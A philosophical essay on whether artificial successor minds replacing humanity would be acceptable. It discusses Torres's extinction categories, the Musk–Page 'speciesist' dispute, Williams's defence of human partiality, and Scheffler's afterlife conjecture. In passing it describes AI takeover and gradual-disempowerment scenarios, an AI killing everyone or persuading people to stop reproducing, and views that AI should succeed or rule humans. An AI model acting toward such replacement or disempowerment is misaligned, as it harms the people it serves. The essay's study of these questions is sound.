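# Pride in Species and the Ethics of Creating Successor Minds That Replace Humanity

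## What replacement means and which reasons bear on it

The ethics of human replacement concerns whether it would be acceptable for human beings to die out and leave the world to artificial minds, if people could build minds more capable than their own and perhaps happier or wiser. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it would be acceptable, or even good. Others hold that human beings may rightly want their own kind to continue, even if something better could exist instead.

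A successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that would take humanity's place in the world. Replacement means that the human species ends, whether by killing, childlessness or slow decline, and that successors exist afterwards. Successionism is the view that replacement would be acceptable or desirable.

The question is no longer only hypothetical. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of their own. The company is pursuing AI that can build its own next generation, while admitting that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. In November, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humans permanently, and who prefers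 this to his greatest fear, that everyone will die.

### Four outcomes that people run together

That employee was comparing two quite different futures, and there are at least two more. The human species might die out and leave nothing behind, or it might die out and leave artificial minds in its place. People might alter themselves step by step until their descendants are no longer human. Or humans might survive but lose control over what happens to them.

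In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes terminal from final extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears for good. Final extinction happens when the species disappears and no successor takes its place. If computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and human numbers then dwindle to zero, terminal extinction has happened but final extinction has not.

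Torres also describes normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The usual candidate is phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experiences. Torres asks the reader to imagine a world exactly like ours, except that its people play music, write poems and drink in bars without feeling anything. Many of the thinkers Torres criticises would call that world worthless, and for them leaving the Earth to unconscious machines would be as bad as leaving it to nobody. In the standard example of an AI gone wrong, a machine kills everyone to make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. On Torres's scheme, this is a terminal and a normative extinction but not a final one, because the machine is itself a successor.

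Gradual transformation is harder to classify. Suppose that over one or two generations people edit their genes, connect their brains to computers and stop ageing, and that the last unmodified humans eventually die. Torres counts this as terminal extinction too, even though it might involve no early deaths and it may be impossible to say which child was the first who was no longer human. Transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to transform themselves, would mostly welcome such a future. Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanist philosophers, has written that permanently closing off this possibility might itself be an existential catastrophe.

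Transhumanists want the beings of the future to be altered versions of us, or at least our descendants, while successionists need not care about this continuity. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" obscures the transhumanist route to the end of the species. Journalists had begun to write about "AI successionists", people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, and readers could easily conclude that nobody else in Silicon Valley wanted the species superseded. Torres says many people there reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to run the world, provided that the posthumans are extensions of themselves. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines.

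Torres recognises a middle position, the "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans live on beside them, but finds it implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. But people keep many things that are useless to them and take up room, such as wolves and ruined abbeys. Whether posthumans would keep us depends on what they value, and Torres offers no evidence about that. Predicting that a person's plans would end the species also doesn't show that the person wants it to end. Torres partly concedes this about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written with some hope about digital human minds, by allowing that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres is still right that if the loss of *Homo sapiens* is what matters, transformation can cause it as surely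 as replacement can.

Disempowerment differs from all of these because the humans are still there. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how it could happen without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not run without people, and that this dependence ends once machines do the work more cheaply. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to please its citizens, and a company that has replaced its staff with AI can spend its growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion to favour further replacement. Anyone who resists replacing people with AI loses ground to those who do not. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale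 problem".

Disempowerment and replacement are easy to confuse in practice. Early that same month Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to be saying that AI should replace the species. They may be right, but a bootloader stays on the disk after the computer has started, so the metaphor taken literally describes a loss of control and leaves open whether humanity dies out.

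### What "humanity" means

Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things. One wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, while the other counts any successors with the right properties as "human" and may be indifferent to the species' survival or even favour superseding it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, tries to find out which of these meanings people really hold. She starts with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings, which implies that humanity ends when the last one dies. She then describes three scenarios in which human beings are still alive and asks whether humanity still exists in them.

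Finneron-Burns calls the first scenario Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being in all lives, would think this better than extinction so long as the survivors' lives are good. She suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. Nobody who had worked to prevent extinction would be much reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived.

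In the Stupid Virus case, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. There are as many people as before, but no complex language, music or science. If humanity has ended in this case, then being humanity depends at least partly on what people can do. Finneron-Burns connects the case with people Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards justice. They should regard the Stupid Virus as no better than extinction, since it destroys what they wanted to protect.

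In Hell on Earth, humans are as numerous and intelligent as before, but everyone is wretched because the climate has collapsed or a totalitarian government rules the world. Anyone who thinks humanity does not survive this must take "humanity" to mean a flourishing community. Finneron-Burns also notes another reading, that humanity might survive without flourishing and merely lose its value. Both readings support much the same conduct.

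"Humanity" may name a species, a set of abilities and achievements, or a community that is doing well, and the choice matters a great deal for replacement. If humanity is a set of abilities, it could outlast every human being. Finneron-Burns imagines that people upload their minds to computers, or that AI becomes conscious, and that the resulting machines do science, make art, have emotions and enjoy more leisure than we do. Bostrom openly accepts that humanity could continue in this way, since he defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, says that his use of the word should cover any new kinds of moral agents to which we give rise. Finneron-Burns comments that both seem to be worried about losing what humans have or could do, and not about human extinction at all.

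Her own definition of humanity includes human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. By that standard, humanity ends in all three scenarios, and also if machines replace us, however well the machines live. She sees that this needs a defence, because it is not obvious why a human body should matter apart from what its owner can do with it. She answers with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Who writes the symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can still matter *to us* that human beings do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

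The definition awkwardly implies that humanity would already have ended under a cruel enough world government, even with eight billion people still alive, and would presumably begin again if they overthrew it. More seriously, the definition doesn't establish whether replacement would be bad. A successionist can accept Finneron-Burns's definition of "humanity", agree that humanity would end, and still ask why anybody should mind. The reason to mind has to come from the kinship.

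### Partial and impartial reasons

Kinship gives people what philosophers call a partial reason, which comes from a person's own attachments or relationships and which others may not share. A father who can save only one of two children from a river and saves his own acts on a partial reason, which the other child's mother does not share. The fact that a child is drowning is an impartial reason to help, because it applies to any bystander. When people apply partial reasons to their whole species, critics often accuse them of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species.

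Impartial reasons depend on which beings have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Dogs are usually said to have moral status and stones are not, since kicking a dog wrongs the dog but kicking a stone wrongs nobody. If successors had moral status, their joys and pains would give everyone, including us, impartial reasons, whereas a laptop that merely printed the word "ouch" would not.

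Even if successors would matter once they existed, we may have no reason to create them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it or would have existed anyway. If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, their decision makes nothing worse on this view, because there is no child who misses out.

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that determines who will exist and is worse for nobody. Parfit's example is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now and so gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she could have given a different child a much better start. The child she has cannot complain, since its only alternative was never to be born and its life is worth living. Most people still feel that she had a reason to wait.

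Replacement is a non-identity case on the largest scale, because no individual in a future of machines would also exist in a future of humans. A strict person-affecting view therefore rules out both the argument that we owe it to the unbuilt machines to make room for them and the argument that replacement would rob unborn humans of their lives. It counts only the effects on those who exist whichever choice is made, chiefly the people alive now. Many philosophers find this too narrow, for the same reason that they think the girl should have waited to have a child.

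### Three positions on extinction

Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad only because of the process of dying out. Torres distinguishes this process, Going Extinct, from the state that follows, Being Extinct, and sorts views on what would be bad about extinction into three positions.

Those who hold an equivalence view think that extinction is exactly as bad as Going Extinct. On this view, if an AI killed everyone, it would be the worst possible catastrophe because no other could have more victims, but it would not be made worse by the victims being the last of their kind. If the killing were instant and painless, whether it was bad would depend on whether death harms the person who dies. If the AI instead used sound arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species died out over a century or so, an equivalence theorist would have no objection.

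On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because killing the last one per cent would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years. Someone who reasons this way will regard even the gentle, persuaded extinction as a disaster. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

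If humanity has successors, though, the further-loss view splits over what has been lost. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo separates reasons based on the welfare of future lives from reasons based on the existence of humanity itself, such as its final value, the value it has for its own sake. Machines with good lives could make up for the lost welfare, and might more than make up for it, which is how Derek Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction. But they could not make up for the loss of something that was valuable because it was humanity. Two further-loss theorists might therefore both condemn an AI that murdered eight billion people, but disagree about whether the value of the future was lost too.

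Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some think that life contains too much suffering, others that human beings do too much damage to the rest of nature. Nearly all of them condemn killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome an AI that persuaded us not to reproduce, but would think that one that killed us had done something terrible, even though the result was good. Successors ought to worry them, however, because a person who wants to end suffering gains little if trillions of new minds can suffer too. Torres also applies the label to transhumanists who want posthumans to supersede the species, but their motive is almost the opposite of Benatar's, since they want more and better life in the universe.

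Suppose that everyone freely decides to have no children, that nobody suffers as a result, and that conscious machines with excellent lives take humanity's place. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this. Neither does a further-loss theorist who counts only welfare, or only art and science. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong must argue either that humanity has a final value that the machines would not inherit, as the philosopher Johann Frick does, or that human beings have a partial reason to want their own kind to go on.

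## Larry Page's charge of speciesism and Bernard Williams's defence of siding with humans

Anyone who wants humanity to continue out of partiality to humans can be accused of prejudice. Elon Musk says Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused him of this, and he repeated the story under oath in April 2026. He was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018, and which he accused of abandoning its mission as a non-profit. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes his testimony. Musk testified that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". When Musk told him that was insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI.

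Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." He wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source non-profit. He also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a top AI researcher, from Google.

This account comes from Musk, who was trying to win a lawsuit. He argued that he had founded a charity to protect humanity and that his partners had betrayed it, and a quarrel with a rival who didn't mind human extinction suits that argument well. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, however, that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk worried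 about safety most when somebody else was in charge.

Accounts also differ on when and where the argument took place. In Roytburg's account, Musk describes a meeting in 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration that year, with Musk replying, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". *The control key* (2023), an article in *Time*, places the party in Napa Valley in 2013, and The Ringer (2026) reports that Musk told the court about a conversation at Page's home. Musk often stayed with Page and raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively, so he may well be combining several evenings into one.

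Roytburg's report has no comment from Page, and the nearest substitute for his own account is a passage in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity*, Page regards digital life as a natural and welcome stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and thinks we should leave digital minds free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. (The AI researcher Richard Sutton has since made a fuller argument of this sort.) Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, drawing on an essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that we should "let the best minds win". These sources give some support for the outlook that Musk describes, but none for the remark about everyone dying. A person can want digital minds to be free because he expects them to be kind. In one account of the party, Page also predicted that humans would eventually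 merge with the machines, which would transform humanity rather than replace it.

Less than six months after the trial, Musk seemed to many people to have changed sides. His post of 5 October about the "biological bootloader" drew more than five million views, and Torres collected some reactions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read Musk as claiming that we are building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also suggested that AI models have moral status. Even if these readers went too far, the post is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony to the jury that he was once insulted for preferring humans.

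### What equal consideration requires

The charge itself doesn't depend much on whether Musk has been consistent. Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" to draw a parallel with racism, and Peter Singer made the parallel famous in *Animal Liberation*. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025) sets out Singer's reasoning that racism is wrong because it breaches the principle of equal consideration of interests, and that speciesism is wrong because it breaches the same principle. Under this principle, a given interest counts equally whoever has it, so if a pig and a child are in equal pain, the two pains matter equally. The principle still allows us to treat them differently, since a pig has no interest in learning to read.

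The principle of equal consideration isn't limited to animals. If a digital mind can suffer, its suffering counts as much as ours, and being made of silicon is no better a reason to disregard it than being a pig. Anyone who would happily torment a conscious machine deserves to be called a speciesist. But Musk, by his own account, was asking about the deaths of all human beings, not proposing to torment anything. Concluding from equal consideration that those deaths would be fine requires several further premises.

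The machines must have interests, which they probably do not if they feel nothing. The interests of machines that nobody has built must also give us a reason to build them. Equal consideration does not imply this, because it governs how we weigh the interests of those who exist or will exist, not whether to bring more of them into existence. On a person-affecting view, we have no such reason. There must also be some obstacle to humans and machines living well side by side, since otherwise the machines' interests would be no argument for our disappearance. Finally, it must be permissible to sacrifice one group for the greater benefit of another, which equal consideration does not establish either, just as treating all patients as equals does not entitle a hospital to kill one and give the bed to somebody healthier.

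Page's reported answer fails the test he was applying to Musk. Eight billion people have an interest in not dying, and saying that their deaths would be fine provided that AI survives gives that interest no weight. "Let the best minds win" is even further from Singer's position, because he devised his argument on behalf of animals such as pigs and hens, which would lose any contest of minds.

Another of Singer's ideas offers a better argument for replacement. He thinks that killing a human is usually more serious than killing another animal because of our superior mental powers, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. If mental powers make a life count for more, a mind far above ours might count for more than we do. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu accepts something like this. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) quotes him as saying that, on his kind of view, "smarter people DO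 have more of a right to live". A successionist who argues this way has given up equality and is defending a ranking with machines at the top.

### Importance to us

Even if that argument for replacement fails, it doesn't follow that anyone is justified in wanting human beings to continue *because* they are human. Bernard Williams, from whom Finneron-Burns borrowed her distinction, defended this kind of preference in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from near the end of his life. He starts with the old belief that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance admirers of human dignity thought they had a great deal. Luther thought that humans were wretched, but also that God was intensely concerned about it. Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about tiny creatures in a vast universe, seemed to put our importance near zero. Williams thinks Russell was muddled,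 because he was still measuring human importance on a cosmic scale that he should have abandoned. If there is no cosmic point of view, there is no cosmic test of significance for human beings to fail. Williams much preferred Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

A person can put humans first without believing that humans are more important in an absolute sense. Humans need only be more important *to us*, which is unsurprising since we are human. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how clever or self-aware they are.

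One objection is that a white racist can also say that white people are more important to *us*. Williams replies that few racists have actually thought "he's black" was enough by itself to justify denying a man a job or a vote. They either discriminated without giving a reason or, when someone demanded one, told falsehoods about black people's intelligence and character. By contrast, we openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and don't back it up with anything else. We could mention language and literature, but it is hard to see why they should settle whom we may eat, unless we add that a world containing literature is simply better. That would bring back the cosmic scale, and Williams points out that even then it isn't clear why humans should come first, since insects would have a strong claim if feats of evolution were what counted.

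Williams concedes that this does not prove the preference for humans innocent, since a prejudice might go so deep that nobody can give reasons for it. But he sees another difference between this preference and racism. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already wrong, because black people can speak for themselves. With animals, that is the only question there could be, because no animal can ask us for a justification. This part of Williams's defence can't be used against a machine that can argue, because the machine could ask why humans should come first.

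Williams then demands reasons from his critics. Singer says killing a person is serious because of properties such as self-awareness, not because of species, and Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, we value human beings too. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the argument relies again on the cosmic scale. Singer's own answer is that suffering is what ultimately matters, and utilitarians often explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks doing that for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anybody who really guided their actions by it would annihilate the planet. He says our sympathies can and should extend to other animals, but they start from human life, and we could not stay sane if we cared equally about everything.

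A set of teaching notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, identifies a weakness in Williams's argument. The judgement that humans are *not* more important than pigs is also a human judgement, and one can think that pain is bad wherever it occurs without assuming a cosmic point of view. Grau largely accepts this, and says that Williams doesn't really disagree with people who value sentience but not humanity as such, except to remind them that their values have no firmer foundation than his. That seems right, and it means that Williams can answer the charge of speciesism but gives Page no reason to change his mind.

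### The visitors

Williams ends with a story about aliens, which is the closest he comes to the question of successors. Suppose that intelligent, reasonable and kind visitors arrive. If they tried to eat us, we would fight them, and there would be no point in debating their rights. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner on the tiger that attacks him: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." But suppose instead that the visitors are good at running peaceful societies, and have found that too much cultural independence makes such societies unstable. They therefore propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, under a slogan such as "Stand up for human beings".

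The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, and Williams thinks we already have this ethical concept. We never need to spell it out, because we have never met another creature who could appeal to *its* species in return.

The collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams takes their position further by imagining that the visitors, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until we are gone. The collaborators might agree. If they hesitated, they would have to wonder whether their hesitation was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

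Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing our species. But he held that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the "tribal instincts" that prompt us to take our own side.

Singer's answer is consistent, and a reader who shares his view will not find it absurd. The story is therefore limited as an argument, since Williams was relying on his audience to recoil. But Singer's condition is very demanding. He would accept the removal of humanity only if nothing else could prevent something much worse. He doesn't say that we should make way for somebody merely cleverer or happier, and an AI developer who takes comfort from his reply would first have to show that humans and machines cannot both do well.

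Savulescu's reply is less clear. He allows a human to resist a superior being who is trying to kill him for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can give someone most reason to abandon his moral duty, as it might for a soldier who deserts. Grau objects that this does not answer Williams's question, which was whether believers in universal principles could justify resistance *morally*. Savulescu argues only that it may sometimes be rational to ignore morality. Elsewhere, though, he suggests that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

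### How much weight can species bear?

Savulescu's main objection is that species is arbitrary. Being human means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and he cannot see why either should matter morally. He imagines that we discover half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't mind much, and concludes that species can't be what we care about.

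Grau answers that the example works only against the biologist's idea of a species. Ordinary people had the idea of a human being long before anyone had heard of chromosomes, and they would go on counting their silicon neighbours as human. Jaquet expects the same reaction to Travis Timmerman's case of Anomaly, a girl born to human parents with a mutation so large that no human could ever have children with her. Most people would say that she is obviously human, whatever geneticists think. Grau also draws on Cora Diamond, who has defended Williams against his critics and whose best-known example is that we do not eat our dead. A corpse isn't rational and can't suffer, so this would be difficult to explain if we cared only about rationality and suffering.

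I think Grau and Diamond have the better of this exchange.

However, this argument creates a problem for anyone worried about replacement. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived among us, then machines that grew up in our families and shared our jokes and funerals might come to count as human too. Loyalty to humanity, understood this way, would give us reason to oppose successors who were strangers to us, but might not give us reason to oppose machines like these.

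Singer and Savulescu also object that Williams's ideal observer notices only suffering. An observer who took in both the world's happiness and its suffering would not want to destroy the world, unless he thought that most lives were not worth living. Grau replies that the extra pleasure would be little consolation to someone who actually felt all that pain. He compares this to Alyosha's refusal, in *The Brothers Karamazov*, to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But Grau's reply shows only that no human being could bear the observer's position. Patients' pain matters even though a surgeon who felt all of it could not operate.

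Jeff McMahan, who wrote his doctorate under Williams, raises two objections that are harder to answer. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir, he agrees that a father has more reason to help his own child than to help a stranger, but says it would be absurd to think the father has much less reason not to *kill* the stranger than not to kill his child. Special relationships strengthen our reasons to benefit people, but do little to weaken our reasons not to harm everyone else. McMahan's second objection is that some relationships count for much more than others, and that belonging to the same species, like belonging to the same race, is at the opposite end of the range from being parent and child.

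McMahan was writing about meat, where these objections are strong because the animals exist and we harm them. The objections are much weaker against someone who declines to build a successor, because the machine does not exist and the refusal harms nobody. The harm would come from replacing people by force. Once conscious machines do exist, McMahan's asymmetry applies to them too, and loyalty to humans would not excuse tormenting them or killing them when they threatened no one.

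His point about weak relationships is also less damaging than it looks, because people can strongly want a group to continue even if they barely favour its individual members. He measures the strength of a loyalty by how much more we would do for one fellow member than for one outsider. But a Welsh speaker might do no more for a stranger from Cardiff than for one from Brittany, and still care very much that Welsh should not die out.

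### Family and tribe

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) defends the preference with less philosophical theory. She agrees with successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she does not see why she should feel differently about humanity.

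Panickssery would accept very gradual change in humans, provided that each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She would accept chimpanzees turning into humans over millions of years, for example. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a much faster version of human evolution inside a computer, if the simulation were accurate and every intermediate generation really lived. So she wants to preserve a line of descent, and she could welcome a future in which *Homo sapiens* had disappeared. This puts her nearer to some transhumanists than her title suggests.

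Panickssery says that the preference is "hardwired in me from biology". One commenter replied that so is his desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress, so having an impulse doesn't mean endorsing it. A second commenter thought the comparison unfair, because vengefulness ruins our other aims and a preference for our own kind need not. The first answered that it can, because he wants there to be many kinds of happy minds and a world reserved for humans might have no room for them. Panickssery's argument depends on whether people endorse the preference after thinking about it, not on its biological origin, and most people do endorse their love for their families.

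A nastier objection is that her argument begins to sound like a white nationalist's if one changes "species" to "race". The white nationalist also prefers his own kind, thinks the preference natural and fears that others will replace his people. Williams would not deny the resemblance. He compares the resisters in his story to Basques defending their identity and warns that group loyalties often come with lies and violence.

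The white nationalist is wrong because he wants to shut out or drive out people who already exist, and he usually lies about them to justify it. Loyalty to one's own group doesn't require any of this. A Basque mother who teaches her children Basque is loyal to her people and wrongs nobody. Someone who opposes building successors isn't proposing to exclude or expel anyone who already exists. If we had already built conscious machines and they were living peacefully among us, a campaign to get rid of them in the name of humanity would deserve much of the criticism we make of racism.

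Panickssery also answers the complaint that her preference binds nobody else. She expects other people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, not to prefer hers, and she hopes they will cooperate in the same spirit to prevent humanity's end. People with different attachments can agree on this, but any successors with attachments of their own could ask for the same permission.

### Pride, loyalty and self-preservation

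People who say they want humanity to survive may be moved by self-preservation, pride or loyalty, and these motives support different claims. Self-preservation is the simplest. Stirner needed no theory of human worth to fight the tiger, and we would need none to resist a machine that was trying to kill us. This is also more than partiality, because anyone can see that a person's interest in staying alive counts for something. Self-preservation therefore supports a very strong claim against violent replacement, but none against peaceful replacement, in which everyone alive lives out a full life and no more children are born.

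Pride is a feeling about what we have done or what we are like. People can be proud, as human beings, that humans eradicated smallpox, even if they had no part in it. But humans will still have eradicated smallpox even if there are no humans in a thousand years. If pride makes us want the work to continue, successors could continue it. A violin maker with no children may be delighted that her apprentice makes better violins than she ever did, and someone proud of having built the successors would presumably want them to do as well as possible. Pride in achievements is therefore a weak basis for objecting to replacement, and it can easily become an argument for it.

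Some achievements are different because we want to accomplish them ourselves. If professionals replace a village choir at its Christmas concert and sing better, the choir's members still don't get what they wanted, which was to sing. Their wish comes more from attachment to the activity and to the people they share it with than from pride in the music.

Pride in being the most intelligent creatures on Earth is more vulnerable, because it depends on a comparison. David Hume observed that we are seldom proud of things that everyone has. Once machines are clearly more intelligent than we are, this pride will rest on a mistake, like the pride people once took in living at the centre of the universe. But people can value thinking well without being the best at it. Chess players still admire human champions although computers have beaten them for decades, and sprinters are not embarrassed that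 motorcycles are faster.

People who side with humans cannot rest humanity's claim to its place on superior intelligence. Williams discusses a similar point that Robert Nozick made about eating meat. If being cleverer entitles us to eat animals, then visitors who were cleverer than us by the same margin would be entitled to eat us. Williams doubted that this argument worked against every meat-eater, since some care about an animal's absolute level of understanding, not how far it falls below ours. But anyone who thinks humans should be in charge *because* they are the cleverest must accept that something cleverer should take over.

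Loyalty doesn't depend on its object being the best. Parents don't stop loving their children when they meet a cleverer child. Unlike self-preservation, loyalty can also support an objection to peaceful replacement, because people who are loyal to a group commonly want it to outlive them. But this objection requires loyalty to humanity as something that continues. Loyalty to the particular people now alive might lead us to respect their decision if they all freely chose to have no children. It is a separate question whether humanity is also worth keeping for its own sake, even when something better could replace it.

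An appeal to loyalty gives no reason to people who have no loyalty to draw on. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from what already moves him, such as his projects, feelings and attachments. If nothing that moves Page would lead him to care whether human beings continue, then on Williams's view he has no reason of loyalty to care, and calling him a traitor will not give him one. He would still have a reason not to disregard the billions of people who do care, provided their interests matter to him at all, as they presumably should to someone who accuses others of speciesism.

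## A world with no more births: what people now alive would lose

Someone who feels no loyalty to humanity may still depend on its having a future. Everyone now alive will die whether or not births continue, and the last generation could still live out their natural span. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the key difference seems to be that people normally die survived by others, and asks why that should matter. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler answers that it matters even to fairly selfish people, because much of what they do makes sense only if others will come after them.

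### Scheffler's infertile world

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) first imagines that you will live a normal life but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. The news would horrify most people, partly because their children and friends would die young. To remove that reason, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. In this scenario, humanity dies out without anyone dying early.

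In James's novel, suicides increase, and the people who carry on suffer from lassitude and a perpetual headache. They lavish attention on dolls and pets. The British government opens "national porn shops" to keep up an interest in sex in case fertility returns. Theo Faron, an Oxford don who narrates part of the book, keeps trying to enjoy books, food and wine, but pleasure comes rarely and feels much like pain.

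Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after we die. His "afterlife conjecture" is that without it people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and stop caring about them. Cancer research is his clearest case, because a cure may take generations to find and its value lies in the patients it would save over a long period. Novelists and historians write partly for readers not yet born. People who keep up a tradition or work for their nation want it to outlast them. Scheffler is less certain about pleasures such as eating a good meal or reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, but he suspects that our idea of a good life assumes that we belong to a chain of generations.

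He allows some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain and would probably still want friends. Games are a less obvious exception. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, so news of extinction cannot make it more pointless.

Scheffler grants that people would be dismayed partly because they would have nobody to look after them in old age, but he thinks they would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe if well-programmed robots took care of them. He also doubts that the dismay is merely shock at a disappointed expectation, because he expects that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He concludes that, in one respect, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival, since the prospect of no more births would dismay us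 more than the knowledge that everyone now alive will soon be dead.

These predictions rest on reflection and a novel rather than empirical evidence. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the prospect of extinction would disturb our attachment to things we value for their own sake. People can also change what they do. A cancer researcher with no future patients might leave the laboratory to nurse her current ones and find that work just as worthwhile.

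Even if people did lose heart, they might be wrong to. Scheffler therefore separates the claim that our *caring* about things depends on our confidence in humanity's future from the claim that their *value* depends on that future. He thinks we tacitly accept both. We would not think our work was worthwhile again just because a drug had made us falsely believe humanity would continue. Whether we are right to accept the second claim depends on the activity. Scheffler finds it hard to deny that cancer research would lose most of its value, but is unsure whether a historian would be right to give up a study of Bulgarian military history. The conjecture is therefore strongest for work with a distant goal, and rather speculative for everyday activities such as eating dinner.

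In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons, appearing just as humans died out, would restore our confidence. If we only want somebody to share our values and continue our ways of life, such beings might do just as well as humans, and humans without our values would be no use. He thinks the new species might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts we would find their emergence as good as our own survival. He believes people want what he calls a personalised relation to the future. They can think of the future as "a party one had to leave early" if their friends, family or at least their community will live on, and he doubts the new species could give them this relation.

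Scheffler's newcomers arrive suddenly, whereas humans would build artificial successors and probably train them on human writing. These successors could know more about Bulgarian military history than anyone alive. If the historian needs competent readers and someone to correct his mistakes, the successors would be enough. They might also give a composer an audience, if they could hear the music as music.

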